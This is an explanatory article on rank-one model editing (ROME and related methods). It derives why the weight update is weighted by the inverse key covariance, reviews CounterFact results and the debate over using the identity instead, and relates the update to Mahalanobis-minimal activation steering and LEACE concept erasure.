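# How rank-one model editing uses the covariance of layer inputs to define a minimal change

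## What does a rank-one edit change in a language model?

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes each prediction using its weights, which are large matrices of numbers learned in training. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT models predict "Seattle", so their weights must somehow encode the Space Needle's location. Knowledge editing changes one such fact by directly altering some of the weights, without retraining the model.

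*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, the method that much of this work builds on. ROME adds a matrix of rank one to a single weight matrix. Its successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Both methods are designed to insert new facts with the smallest possible change, where the size of a change is how much it disturbs the edited layer's outputs on ordinary text. They compute that disturbance from a table of statistics about the layer's inputs, which the literature calls a covariance.

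### Keys, values and the matrix between them

GPT models and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer carries one vector per token, the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies its input x by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W:

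k = σ(W_in x), v = Wk

The vector k that enters W is the *key*, and the vector v that comes out is the *value*. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention modules. The value is only what the MLP adds at that token; the full hidden state also contains what earlier layers added.

Newer models such as Llama-3 and Qwen3 compute the key k differently, using a gated MLP (*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, 2025). The gated MLP multiplies x by two matrices separately, applies a nonlinearity to one of the results, and then multiplies the two entry by entry. The layer still multiplies k by W afterward, so an edit to W alone doesn't need to account for how k was computed. *MuEdit* (2026) and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) therefore keep the same definitions of key and value.

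The idea that a matrix can serve as a memory is fifty years old. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors by multiplying each value by its key, which gives a matrix, and adding all these matrices together. In the notation used here, W is the sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ. To recall a value, one multiplies W by its key. If all keys have length one, the result is

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), summed over all the other pairs i

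The first term is the desired value. The rest is crosstalk, which vanishes only if the keys are orthogonal. Anderson (1972) reached much the same construction from a model of neurons in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, and called the memory "interactive" because the stored traces affect each other. This interaction causes side effects in editing. Because a single matrix holds all the pairs, a change made for one key also affects every key that overlaps with it.

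Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, improved on the plain sum by using ordinary least squares to choose the matrix that minimises the total squared error over all pairs. Recall is then exact whenever the keys are linearly independent, even if they are not orthogonal. When there are too many keys to be linearly independent, recall is the best available approximation by that measure.

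Meng and colleagues treat the W of a trained transformer as a memory of this least-squares kind. This is a hypothesis, because training rewarded only good next-token predictions. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets the same layers differently. It treats each neuron as a separate memory cell, with a key that detects a pattern in the text and a value that favours certain next tokens. The activations are coefficients that weight the cells. ROME instead treats the whole activation vector as one key. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, but they suggest different edits. The per-neuron view suggests searching for the few neurons responsible for a fact, whereas ROME changes W's response to a direction that may involve thousands of neurons.

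The associative-memory view applies to any linear map, not just those in MLPs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) inserted facts into Mamba, a recurrent architecture without MLP modules, by making rank-one updates to its projection matrices.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

ROME needs a layer, a key and a value to make a model answer "Paris" where it used to answer "Seattle". Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's tokens until the model's prediction failed, then restored the original hidden states one place at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The middle-layer MLPs had a large effect at the subject's last token, and the team chose layer 18 for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

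The edited layer need not be where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that, over 652 facts in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success. Adding the causal-tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The relation between tracing and editing success may differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between the two across layers of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

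The edited key, k*, must represent the Space Needle wherever the name appears. GPT's tokeniser splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so k* is based on the key at "le". That key varies somewhat with the words before it, so Meng and colleagues had the model generate short random texts, put the subject after each, and averaged the keys at the last subject token. Their main text reports 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but their implementation notes report 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The averaging helps a little, raising the overall score on their benchmark from 86.1 with no prefix to 89.2 with the 20 prefixes.

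**The value.** Next comes v*, the output that the MLP should give at "le" so that the model goes on to say "Paris". No formula supplies it. Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent on a vector z, which they substitute for the MLP's output at that token while every weight stays as it was. The quantity they minimise has two parts:

- the average of −log P("Paris") over the prefixes, when the model reads the prompt about the Space Needle's location with z in place;
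- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" with z in place and its original predictions there. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part.

The KL term is needed because a GPT model cannot attend to later tokens. At "le", the model has processed the name but none of the words after it, so sentences that begin with the name produce the same key whether they are about the tower's location, height or architect. The new value therefore has to encode Paris while preserving everything else the old value contributed. The KL term protects this other information only weakly, because it uses a single generic sentence about what kind of thing the subject is. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL produced a passage in which the game had long served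 as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift.

Because the edit depends on the subject, it also works in only one direction. A prompt that begins "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" does not produce the Space Needle's key before the model answers, so changing that answer takes a second edit.

Once k* and v* are fixed, the rest is linear algebra. Before the edit, the layer returns Wk* for the key k*, so its output there must change by the *residual* r = v* − Wk*. ROME produces this change by adding a matrix to W. The whole procedure takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

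### Why one fact leaves so many choices

A matrix of rank one is the product of a column vector and a row vector. Take r for the column and, for the row, any vector u with u·k* = 1. The edited matrix is W + ruᵀ, and at the edited key it gives

(W + ruᵀ)k* = Wk* + r(u·k*) = Wk* + r = v*

So rank one is enough for one fact, and exactly enough, since a change of rank zero would be no change. But the requirement u·k* = 1 is a single equation, while u has as many entries as the layer has neurons. Infinitely many vectors u satisfy it, and changes of higher rank add still more solutions. Kohonen and Ruohonen's general formula for a matrix that fits given pairs makes this plain. Applied to the one pair of k* and r, it gives every possible change to W as

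r wᵀ + Y(I − k* wᵀ), with w = k*/(k*·k*)

where I is the identity matrix and Y is any matrix whatever of the right shape. The part with Y gives zero at k*, so the new fact puts no constraint on it.

These solutions differ in their effects on other keys. For any other key k, a rank-one edit changes the output by r(u·k). The fact determines r, and the choice of u determines how much of r is added to the output for each k.

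The choice of u affects how much the edit disturbs ordinary text, as a made-up layer with two neurons shows. Let k* be (1, 1), and suppose that on ordinary text nine keys in ten are (1, 0) and the tenth is (0, 1). The edit works with either u = (1, 0) or u = (0, 1), but the first also adds all of r to the output at nine ordinary tokens in ten, and the second does so at only one in ten. The choice that changes the weights least, measured by the sum of squared changes, is u = (½, ½), which adds half of r at every ordinary token. The average squared length of the disturbance over ordinary keys is 0.9|r|², 0.1|r|² and 0.25|r|² for the three choices. The best possible u is (0.1, 0.9), which gives 0.09|r|². It relies mostly on the neuron that ordinary text seldom uses.

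The new fact therefore can't supply the criterion for the "smallest change". *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already given one for networks that generate images. Among all matrices that satisfy the new pair exactly, it chooses the one with the lowest squared error on the old pairs. Meng and colleagues applied this criterion to language models. ROME's u, which is proportional to C⁻¹k*, minimizes the *expected disturbance*, which is the mean squared change in the layer's output over ordinary keys.

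### The matrix C

C is the *key covariance*. To compute it, one runs ordinary text through the model (Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia), collects the keys at the layer in question, multiplies each key by its own transpose, and averages:

C = E[kkᵀ]

The entry of C in row i and column j is the average product of the activations of neurons i and j. Each diagonal entry is therefore a neuron's mean squared activation, while the other entries show which neurons fire together. In the two-neuron layer, C has 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any direction u, uᵀCu is the average of (u·k)² over ordinary text, which measures how large a component ordinary keys have along u. Multiplying it by |r|² gives the expected disturbance.

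Strictly speaking, C is a second-moment matrix. Computing a covariance would require first subtracting the mean key μ from every key, so C = covariance + μμᵀ. Bau and colleagues note that the two are equal only if the keys average to zero. In a transformer they generally do not, because the nonlinearity passes positive activations and suppresses most negative ones. The mean also needs to stay in because the edit multiplies the whole key. If all ordinary keys share the same large component along some direction, an edit along that direction would shift the output at every token. A centred covariance would show no variation along that direction, so using it would place no penalty on edits there.

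### How CounterFact scores an edit

Low disturbance inside one layer is a means to an end, and researchers judge the edited model by what it predicts. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for this. It has 21,919 records, each pairing a true fact with a false replacement that the model initially finds unlikely, so that a success cannot come from something the model was about to output anyway. Three scores, each a percentage, compare the probabilities of the new and the old answer after the edit:

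- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for editing.
- *Generalisation* is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt.
- *Specificity* is the degree to which unrelated facts stay as they were. CounterFact measures it by the *neighbourhood score*, on prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is true. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city these might be the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. The score is the share of such prompts on which the old answer remains more probable than the new one.

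Neighbours make a hard test on purpose. Their keys lie close to k*, so a linear edit is most likely to spill over onto them. An older benchmark, zsRE, draws its unrelated facts at random and hardly registers damage: GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 on them before editing, 24.2 after ROME and 23.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues obtained these figures for the same model over 7,500 records:

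| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalisation | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score is 78.1 before editing, because the model already gets some neighbours wrong. ROME lowers the score by 2.7 points and plain fine-tuning by almost 38. The capped version of fine-tuning also makes a small change by one reasonable definition, and it leaves most neighbours unaffected but often fails on paraphrases. This suggests that the way we measure the size of a change matters, but the evidence is inconclusive because the capped runs also edited a different layer and optimised differently.

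A neighbourhood score can stay high even when an edit changes the model's probabilities substantially. If an edit cuts the probability of the right answer for a neighbour from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of the new, wrong answer to 0.2, the prompt still counts as a success because the right answer remains more probable. The version of the score that Hase and colleagues use would reflect the change, since it reaches its maximum only if the probability of the new answer stays the same.

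## Why is the update weighted by the inverse covariance of the keys?

Infinitely many updates to W would make the model give Paris as the Space Needle's location, and ROME uses the one that changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text least. A short derivation from that requirement alone gives the formula with C⁻¹.

### Deriving the update

Let Δ be the change in W. The new fact requires Δk* = r. For any other key k the output changes by Δk, so the expected disturbance is

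E|Δk|² = E[tr(ΔkkᵀΔᵀ)] = tr(ΔCΔᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ordinary text affects this cost only through C.

The problem is now to minimise tr(ΔCΔᵀ) subject to Δk* = r. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector λ of unknown numbers, one for each entry of the output. It multiplies the constraint, and the product joins the cost:

L(Δ, λ) = ½ tr(ΔCΔᵀ) − λᵀ(Δk* − r)

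At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to Δ is zero. This gives

ΔC = λk*ᵀ, and therefore Δ = λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint determines λ. Multiplying both sides by k* gives r = λq, where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is a single number, the *squared Mahalanobis length* of the edited key. So λ = r/q, and the update is

Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/q

This is the rank-one change ruᵀ with u = C⁻¹k*/q. The problem didn't require rank one, but the solution has it because each row of Δ produces one entry of the output, and the row that minimizes the change is always u multiplied by the corresponding entry of r.

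To check that Δ is the minimum, we can compare it with any other matrix that writes the fact, which must equal Δ + E for some nonzero E with Ek* = 0. The objective for Δ + E is tr(ΔCΔᵀ) + tr(ECEᵀ), because the cross term is proportional to Ek* and vanishes. The second term is positive as long as C is invertible, which is true when the ordinary keys span the input space. If they left some direction unused, an editor could change W along it without changing the outputs for ordinary keys, which some later methods exploit.

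C⁻¹ reduces the weight on neurons that are often active, and it also accounts for correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a mean squared activation of 1, and the average product of their activations is 0.9, so they usually fire together. Let k* be (1, 0), a key that activates only the first. The formula gives u = (1, −0.9). On most ordinary tokens, the second neuron's contribution cancels most of the first's, so the mean squared change in the layer's output is only 0.19|r|². Ignoring the correlation and dividing each entry of k* by that neuron's mean squared activation would give u = (1, 0) and a mean squared change of |r|².

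The expected disturbance counts all output directions equally, although some of them probably matter more to the model's predictions than others. Weighting them differently would not change the edit. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove this for the cost tr(GΔCΔᵀ), where the matrix G determines how much each output direction counts. The same Δ minimises it for every positive semi-definite G. The constraint fixes the whole of r, so G has nothing left to trade off. (If G gives some direction no weight at all, other edits tie with this one, but none costs less.)

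This result helps justify the criterion. K-FAC is a standard approximation to how sensitive a network's predictions are to a layer's weights. It combines an input matrix, which is C, with an output matrix built from gradients, which can serve as G. To the extent that K-FAC is accurate, ROME's update is therefore also the one that changes the model's predictions least, even though ROME never computes gradients on ordinary text.

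### The same update in image models

Bau and colleagues derived this update for two image generators, StyleGANv2 and Progressive GAN. They wanted to change a rule, such as what appears on top of a tower, in every image the network could produce. They first considered adjusting all the weights and measuring disturbance in the finished images, but with so many weights, the network could fit the edited examples without changing the general rule. They therefore altered only one layer and measured disturbance in that layer's output.

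The direction C⁻¹k* doesn't depend on the new value. If the edit placed the Space Needle in Rome instead of Paris, r would change but u would stay the same. An editor can also compute C once for each layer and reuse it for every fact.

In these generators, nonlinear steps follow the matrix multiplication within a layer, so no closed formula gives the right coefficient for C⁻¹k*. Bau and colleagues restricted the change to directions of this form and found the coefficients by gradient descent. They compared this with less restricted edits on 10,000 generated images. The table shows the unwanted change, measured as perceptual distance outside the targeted region, so lower is better.

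| Permitted change | Adding smiles | Domes to spires | Domes to trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, covariance-weighted directions, projected gradient descent | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One layer, covariance-weighted directions, coefficients optimised directly | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One layer, any direction | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| All weights | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The restricted edit was also better at turning domes into spires. It correctly changed 92 per cent of dome pixels, compared with 81 per cent when the direction was left free and 41 per cent when all weights were free. On faces, it had a smaller effect than the edit with the direction left free, raising the share of images with smiles from 78 to 84 per cent rather than to 91 per cent.

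These results support restricting an edit to a few directions. They are weaker evidence for weighting by C⁻¹, because none of the alternatives used the unweighted direction k*. The optimiser also made a large difference, since the top two rows of the table allow the same directions but the unwanted change is 3.5 to 5 times larger in the second.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues applied the same kind of update to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021). They took a single photograph of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and edited a classifier to process the snowy road as an ordinary one. The edited classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow. But on 246 test images containing snow, its accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a difference of three images. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable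 Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the same rank-one update, also outside language models.

The update is simpler to apply in language models because the output of W enters the hidden state with no further nonlinearity, so the closed-form solution gives the whole edit. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) still use this form to edit Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and describe ROME as a minimum-disturbance update.

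### Does W have to be a least-squares memory?

Both Bau and colleagues and Meng and colleagues reached the formula from the least-squares view of W. With the old keys as the columns of a matrix K and the old values as the columns of V, they minimised |ŴK − V|² over the edited matrix Ŵ, subject to Ŵk* = v*. The Lagrange multiplier then gives

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + λk*ᵀ

To isolate the change in W, they subtracted the equation WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, which leaves (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = λk*ᵀ. This is the condition derived above, with KKᵀ in place of C. (KKᵀ is a sum over keys and C is an average, but any constant factor cancels in the update.)

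The subtracted equation holds only if W is already the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which training does not guarantee. If it isn't, the solution contains an additional term that refits W to V and is unrelated to the new fact.

Minimising the disturbance avoids this assumption because it takes the layer's current outputs as the values to preserve. V then equals WK, and the subtracted equation becomes WKKᵀ = WKKᵀ, which holds for any W. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) formulates the problem this way, minimising |ŴK₀ − WK₀| for a set of keys K₀ whose outputs should stay the same. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) gives the same objective for ROME's single edit. Bau and colleagues had also started with the disturbance before turning to least squares.

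The formula gives the least disturbing edit for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, so ROME's success is not evidence that MLP layers are least-squares memories.

The two derivations also give C different meanings. In the least-squares version, which is still common and is used in *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, C should come from the keys that the layer stored during training. The latter paper notes that this C cannot be computed directly because the pretraining process is opaque, and that any other text gives only an estimate. In the disturbance version, C comes from whatever text the editor wants to leave undisturbed. Using Wikipedia is then a decision about what to protect, which can be a poor one even if the estimate of C is perfect.

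### What an edit costs

Substituting u = C⁻¹k*/q into the cost gives uᵀCu = q/q² = 1/q. The smallest possible expected disturbance is therefore

|r|²/q

A key has a large q if much of it lies along directions in which ordinary keys have small components. Editing such a key therefore changes the layer's outputs for ordinary keys less than editing a typical key does, for the same change in output at the edited key. Bau and colleagues also interpret q as information. If ordinary keys followed a zero-mean Gaussian distribution with covariance C, the negative logarithm of a key's probability density would be q/2 plus a constant. The derivation does not assume a Gaussian, since it uses only the second moments of the keys.

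Editing a typical key causes a larger expected disturbance. Suppose that k* itself occurs at a fraction p of ordinary tokens. Any successful edit must change the output by r at all of those tokens, so the expected disturbance is at least p|r|², and therefore q can't exceed 1/p.

Changing the output for a rare key can still disturb the outputs for common keys. In the previous section's layer, where 90% of ordinary keys are (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 1), the edited key (1, 1) never occurs in ordinary text, but its q is only about 11 because it is the sum of the two ordinary keys. A linear edit can't change the output for the sum without changing the output for at least one of those two keys.

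For ordinary keys, the average of q is equal to the number of neurons d:

E[kᵀC⁻¹k] = tr(C⁻¹E[kkᵀ]) = tr(C⁻¹C) = d

In GPT-2 XL, d is 6,400. If k* has this average q, the smallest expected disturbance is |r|²/6,400, so the root-mean-square change in the output at ordinary tokens is about |r|/80. This helps to explain how a change to a matrix that acts on every token can leave most text nearly intact. With thousands of dimensions, there is usually a direction that overlaps strongly with one key and only weakly with the rest.

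The figure of 1/80 is idealised, and an actual edit could do considerably better or worse. It assumes that the editor knows C exactly, but in practice C is estimated from a sample. A particular subject's q may also be far from the average. ROME's k* is an average of keys from several contexts, and because q is convex, the q of k* can't exceed the average q of those keys. The root mean square also doesn't show how the disturbance is distributed. An edit that added all of r at one token in 6,400 and nothing anywhere else would have the same root mean square as one that added 1/80 of r at every token.

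The expected disturbance also depends on r, the required change in output, and doubling r quadruples it. C does not limit the size of r, because gradient descent determines v* before C enters the calculation. An edit to an unusual key can therefore still be disruptive if r is large.

### Comparison with the smallest change in the weights

The obvious alternative is to minimise the sum of squared changes to the weights. This is the same problem with the identity matrix in place of C, and its solution is

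u = k*/|k*|²

We can call this the Euclidean choice. It treats all input directions alike, however often ordinary keys use them.

A layer with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose their mean squared activations on ordinary text are 4 and 0.25, and the average product of the two activations is zero, so that C = diag(4, 0.25), with these two numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k* be (1, 1). Every u that works has the form (a, 1 − a), and the expected disturbance is

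(4a² + 0.25(1 − a)²)|r|²

This is smallest at a = 1/17, or about 0.059. The formula gives the same answer, because C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 4), q is 4.25, and dividing C⁻¹k* by q gives (0.059, 0.941).

| Choice of u | u | Expected disturbance, relative to the squared length of r | Squared length of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-weighted | (0.059, 0.941) | 0.235 | 0.89 |
| Euclidean | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.06 | 0.5 |

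Both edits produce exactly r at k*. The Euclidean edit also changes the output at ordinary tokens by 1.03|r| in root mean square, so it affects ordinary text about as strongly as the fact it is meant to change. The covariance-weighted edit reduces this to 0.49|r| by relying almost entirely on the quieter neuron, but it changes the weights more. The sum of squared weight changes, |r|²|u|², is 0.89|r|² for the covariance-weighted edit and 0.5|r|² for the Euclidean edit. The covariance-weighted edit can never have a smaller sum than the Euclidean edit, and the difference may matter when weight changes accumulate over many edits.

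For any layer, the Euclidean edit's expected disturbance divided by the covariance-weighted edit's is

(k*ᵀCk*)(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)/|k*|⁴

By the Kantorovich inequality, this ratio is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is C's condition number, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. The eigenvalues are the mean squared components of ordinary keys along C's principal directions, so κ compares the most heavily used direction with the least used. In the example, κ is 16 and the bound is about 4.5. The ratio equals the bound exactly because k* has equal components along the two directions, which is the worst case. If k* lay entirely along one principal direction, the two choices of u would be identical and the ratio would be 1.

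When κ is large, the ceiling is roughly κ/4. That can be an enormous number in a real layer, where some directions are hardly used at all, so it says little about a particular edit. A rough average is more informative. If all ordinary keys had the same length, the Euclidean edit's expected disturbance, averaged over these keys, would be

|r|² tr(C²)/(tr C)²

This equals |r|²/d only if all of C's eigenvalues are equal. If one direction accounted for a tenth of the keys' total squared length, as the direction of the mean key easily could, the average would be at least 0.01|r|². The root-mean-square change would then be at least |r|/10, compared with |r|/80 in the idealised calculation for GPT-2 XL.

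Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, nevertheless argue for the Euclidean choice. They edited several facts about the same subject together. The models recalled the new facts when given the declarative sentences used for editing, but often failed when given questions or instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subject's key barely differed between these forms, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but with covariance weighting this small difference shifted the edit's output by 26.1 on average. The model lost the new answer when the shift exceeded about 23.3. Replacing C with the identity reduced the shift to 17.4.

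Their explanation is that C⁻¹ amplifies differences along directions that ordinary keys seldom use. In the two-neuron example, if a question lowered the second entry of the key from 1 to 0.8, the covariance-weighted edit would lose 19 per cent of its effect and the Euclidean edit 10 per cent. If it lowered the first entry instead, the losses would be 1 per cent and 10 per cent. So the more robust choice depends on how keys vary between phrasings. If they varied along the same directions as ordinary keys, and in the same proportions, then by the derivation above, covariance weighting would minimise the average squared shift.

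The measurements suggest that keys vary differently between phrasings, at least for these edits. Liu and colleagues' mathematical argument is less convincing. It assumes that k*ᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where δ is the difference between the two keys, but if that were true, the edit's output would hardly shift. Their comparison also uses a form of the update that enforces Δk* = r only approximately. Replacing C with the identity can therefore weaken the edit at k* itself, which might account for part of the smaller shift.

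Liu and colleagues also consider C redundant for specificity, because keys of different subjects are almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison. Their full method, which replaces C with the identity and also computes v* differently, scored 63.3 on specificity in the Qwen model, against 63.8 for the closest covariance-weighted method. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the scores were 64.8 and 65.2. Success on the edited facts rose by more than 11 points in both models, so using the identity looks reasonable for this task. But the cosine similarities compare only the keys of subjects, whereas C averages over every token in ordinary text, so an edit made without C could still cause a larger disturbance at other tokens.

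## Is this the same as a Mahalanobis-minimal change to an activation?

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering the vectors passing through the network while it runs, leaving the weights alone. Steering methods also aim for small changes, and some measure them by Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse covariance of the activations. ROME measures its change with C instead, even though its formula contains C⁻¹ and q is a squared Mahalanobis length. Its solution generally points in a different direction from the Mahalanobis-minimal change to an activation. The two problems are still closely related, and one method for removing a concept from activations solves exactly the same problem as ROME.

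### The smallest change to an activation

The Mahalanobis distance between a vector x and a distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ is

√((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

With one neuron, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several neurons, it also accounts for the correlations between them. The Mahalanobis length of a change δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), so a change is short if it lies along directions in which activations vary a lot.

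Let w be a linear readout, such as a probe trained to detect French text, which gives an activation x the score w·x. Suppose we want to raise the score by s with the shortest possible δ. Minimising δᵀΣ⁻¹δ subject to w·δ = s gives the condition Σ⁻¹δ = λw, so δ is a multiple of Σw. The constraint determines the multiple:

δ = sΣw/(wᵀΣw)

The shortest change δ has squared Mahalanobis length s²/(wᵀΣw). Since wᵀΣw is the variance of the score, the Mahalanobis length is |s| divided by the score's standard deviation.

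Entry i of Σw is the covariance between neuron i and the score. The formula moves each neuron by the amount that a linear regression on the score would predict if the score rose by s. If French text usually activates another neuron, the change raises that neuron too, even if the probe gives it no weight.

Some steering methods move along w instead of Σw. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) shows that adding a probe's weights to an activation moves it along the Euclidean gradient of the probe's log-odds. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that the shortest Euclidean path across the boundary between two classes is perpendicular to it, along w. The proof assumes that this perpendicular is also a principal direction of Σ. In that case Σw is parallel to w, so the shortest change has the same direction under both the Euclidean and Mahalanobis measures of length.

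### Vectors and the functions that read them

The weight edit swaps the roles of the vector and the readout. The vector k* is fixed, and the editor looks for a readout u that gives 1 at k* and values as close to 0 as possible on other inputs.

| | Activation edit | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | readout w | key k* |
| To be found | change δ with w·δ = s | readout u with u·k* = 1 |
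| Cost | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ | uᵀCu |
| Solution | sΣw/(wᵀΣw) | C⁻¹k*/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) |
| Lowest cost | s²/(wᵀΣw) | 1/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) |

If the activations average to zero, Σ and C are the same matrix, so we can compare the two solutions directly. In the previous section's example, two neurons usually fire together, each with a mean squared activation of 1, and the average product of their activations is 0.9. To raise a readout w = (1, 0) by one, the activation edit adds (1, 0.9), which raises both neurons. To write a fact at k* = (1, 0), the weight edit instead uses u = (1, −0.9), which gives the second neuron a negative weight.

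The edits also differ when the neurons are uncorrelated, as in the earlier example with mean squared activations of 4 and 0.25. If w and k* are both (1, 1), the activation edit is (0.941, 0.059) and the weight edit is (0.059, 0.941). A change of one unit is typical for the first neuron, which has a standard deviation of 2, so the activation edit mostly changes that neuron, while the weight edit mostly changes the weight on the second.

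Mathematicians call this relation between the two problems duality. Activations and keys are vectors, whereas w and u are linear functions that take a vector and return a number. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but a change of units rescales them in opposite directions. If we recorded one neuron's activation in units ten times smaller, its entry in every activation would be ten times larger, so its entry in w would have to be ten times smaller to keep the score the same. Multiplying a readout by Σ gives something that scales like an activation, and multiplying a key by C⁻¹ gives something that scales like a readout. Using w directly as the change to an activation, or k* directly as u, gives an answer that depends on the units.

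The two measures of change are also linked. A linear readout u has mean squared output uᵀCu on ordinary text. Among readouts for which this equals 1, the largest possible squared output at k* is k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, or q. So q is the largest possible ratio of a readout's squared output at k* to its mean squared output on ordinary text. ROME uses the readout that reaches this maximum, scaled to give exactly 1 at k*, so the mean squared change it makes to the layer's output on ordinary text is |r|²/q.

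Applying one solution after the other returns the starting point. If u is ROME's readout for k*, then Cu = k*/q and uᵀCu = 1/q, so by the activation formula the cheapest change that raises this readout by one is

δ = Cu/(uᵀCu) = k*

Whitening, which multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), removes the difference between the two problems. Ordinary keys then have the same mean square in every direction, so both solutions become ordinary projections. Verma and colleagues use this transformation to calculate how much of a ROME edit carries over to the same fact in another language, and describe the geometry of the keys under C⁻¹ as "Mahalanobis-type".

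### Erasing a concept is a rank-one edit

Concept erasure removes one kind of information, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the linear map P that changes activations least while leaving linear classifiers no better at detecting the concept than a constant guess. They proved that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess exactly when the concept's label z has zero covariance with every component of the activation.

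For a binary concept, let k* be the vector of covariances between the components of x and the label, and assume for now that the activations average to zero. Applying P to the activations also multiplies this vector by P, so erasing the concept requires Pk* = 0. With P written as I + Δ, the problem is to minimise

E|Px − x|² = E|Δx|² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), subject to Δk* = −k*

This is ROME's problem for a layer whose weight matrix W is the identity, with v* = 0 and therefore r = −k*. ROME's formula gives

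P = I − k*(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ/q

Belrose and colleagues write their solution as P = I − A⁻¹ΠA, where A = C^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix and Π is the orthogonal projection onto Ak*. For a single vector, Π = Ak*(Ak*)ᵀ/|Ak*|². Since AA = C⁻¹ and |Ak*|² = q, A⁻¹ΠA equals k*k*ᵀC⁻¹/q, and the two formulas agree.

We can check this with an example from the same paper. A feature x₁ and a label z are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a second feature is x₂ = x₁ + z. The covariance matrix C has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and k* is (0, 1) because only x₂ is correlated with the label. Then C⁻¹k* = (−1, 1) and q = 1, so P has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), which is the answer Belrose and colleagues give. P replaces x₂ with x₁, the best guess at x₂ that doesn't use the label, and the mean squared change is 1. The orthogonal projection, which uses k* in place of C⁻¹k*, also erases the label,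 but it sets x₂ to zero and the mean squared change is 2.

For a binary concept, k* is proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. The readout C⁻¹k* is then proportional to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. Fisher's version uses the covariance within each group instead of C, but the direction is the same. LEACE thus measures the concept with Fisher's discriminant and subtracts a matching multiple of μ₁ − μ₀.

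The same two directions appear in steering. For two Gaussian classes that share a covariance Σ, *WAQS* (2026) steers along the discriminant Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), and justifies steering along the difference in means only when Σ is the identity. The discriminant direction raises the discriminant most for a given Euclidean length, but for a given Mahalanobis length the direction that does so is ΣΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the difference in means for any Σ.

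### Other choices of v*

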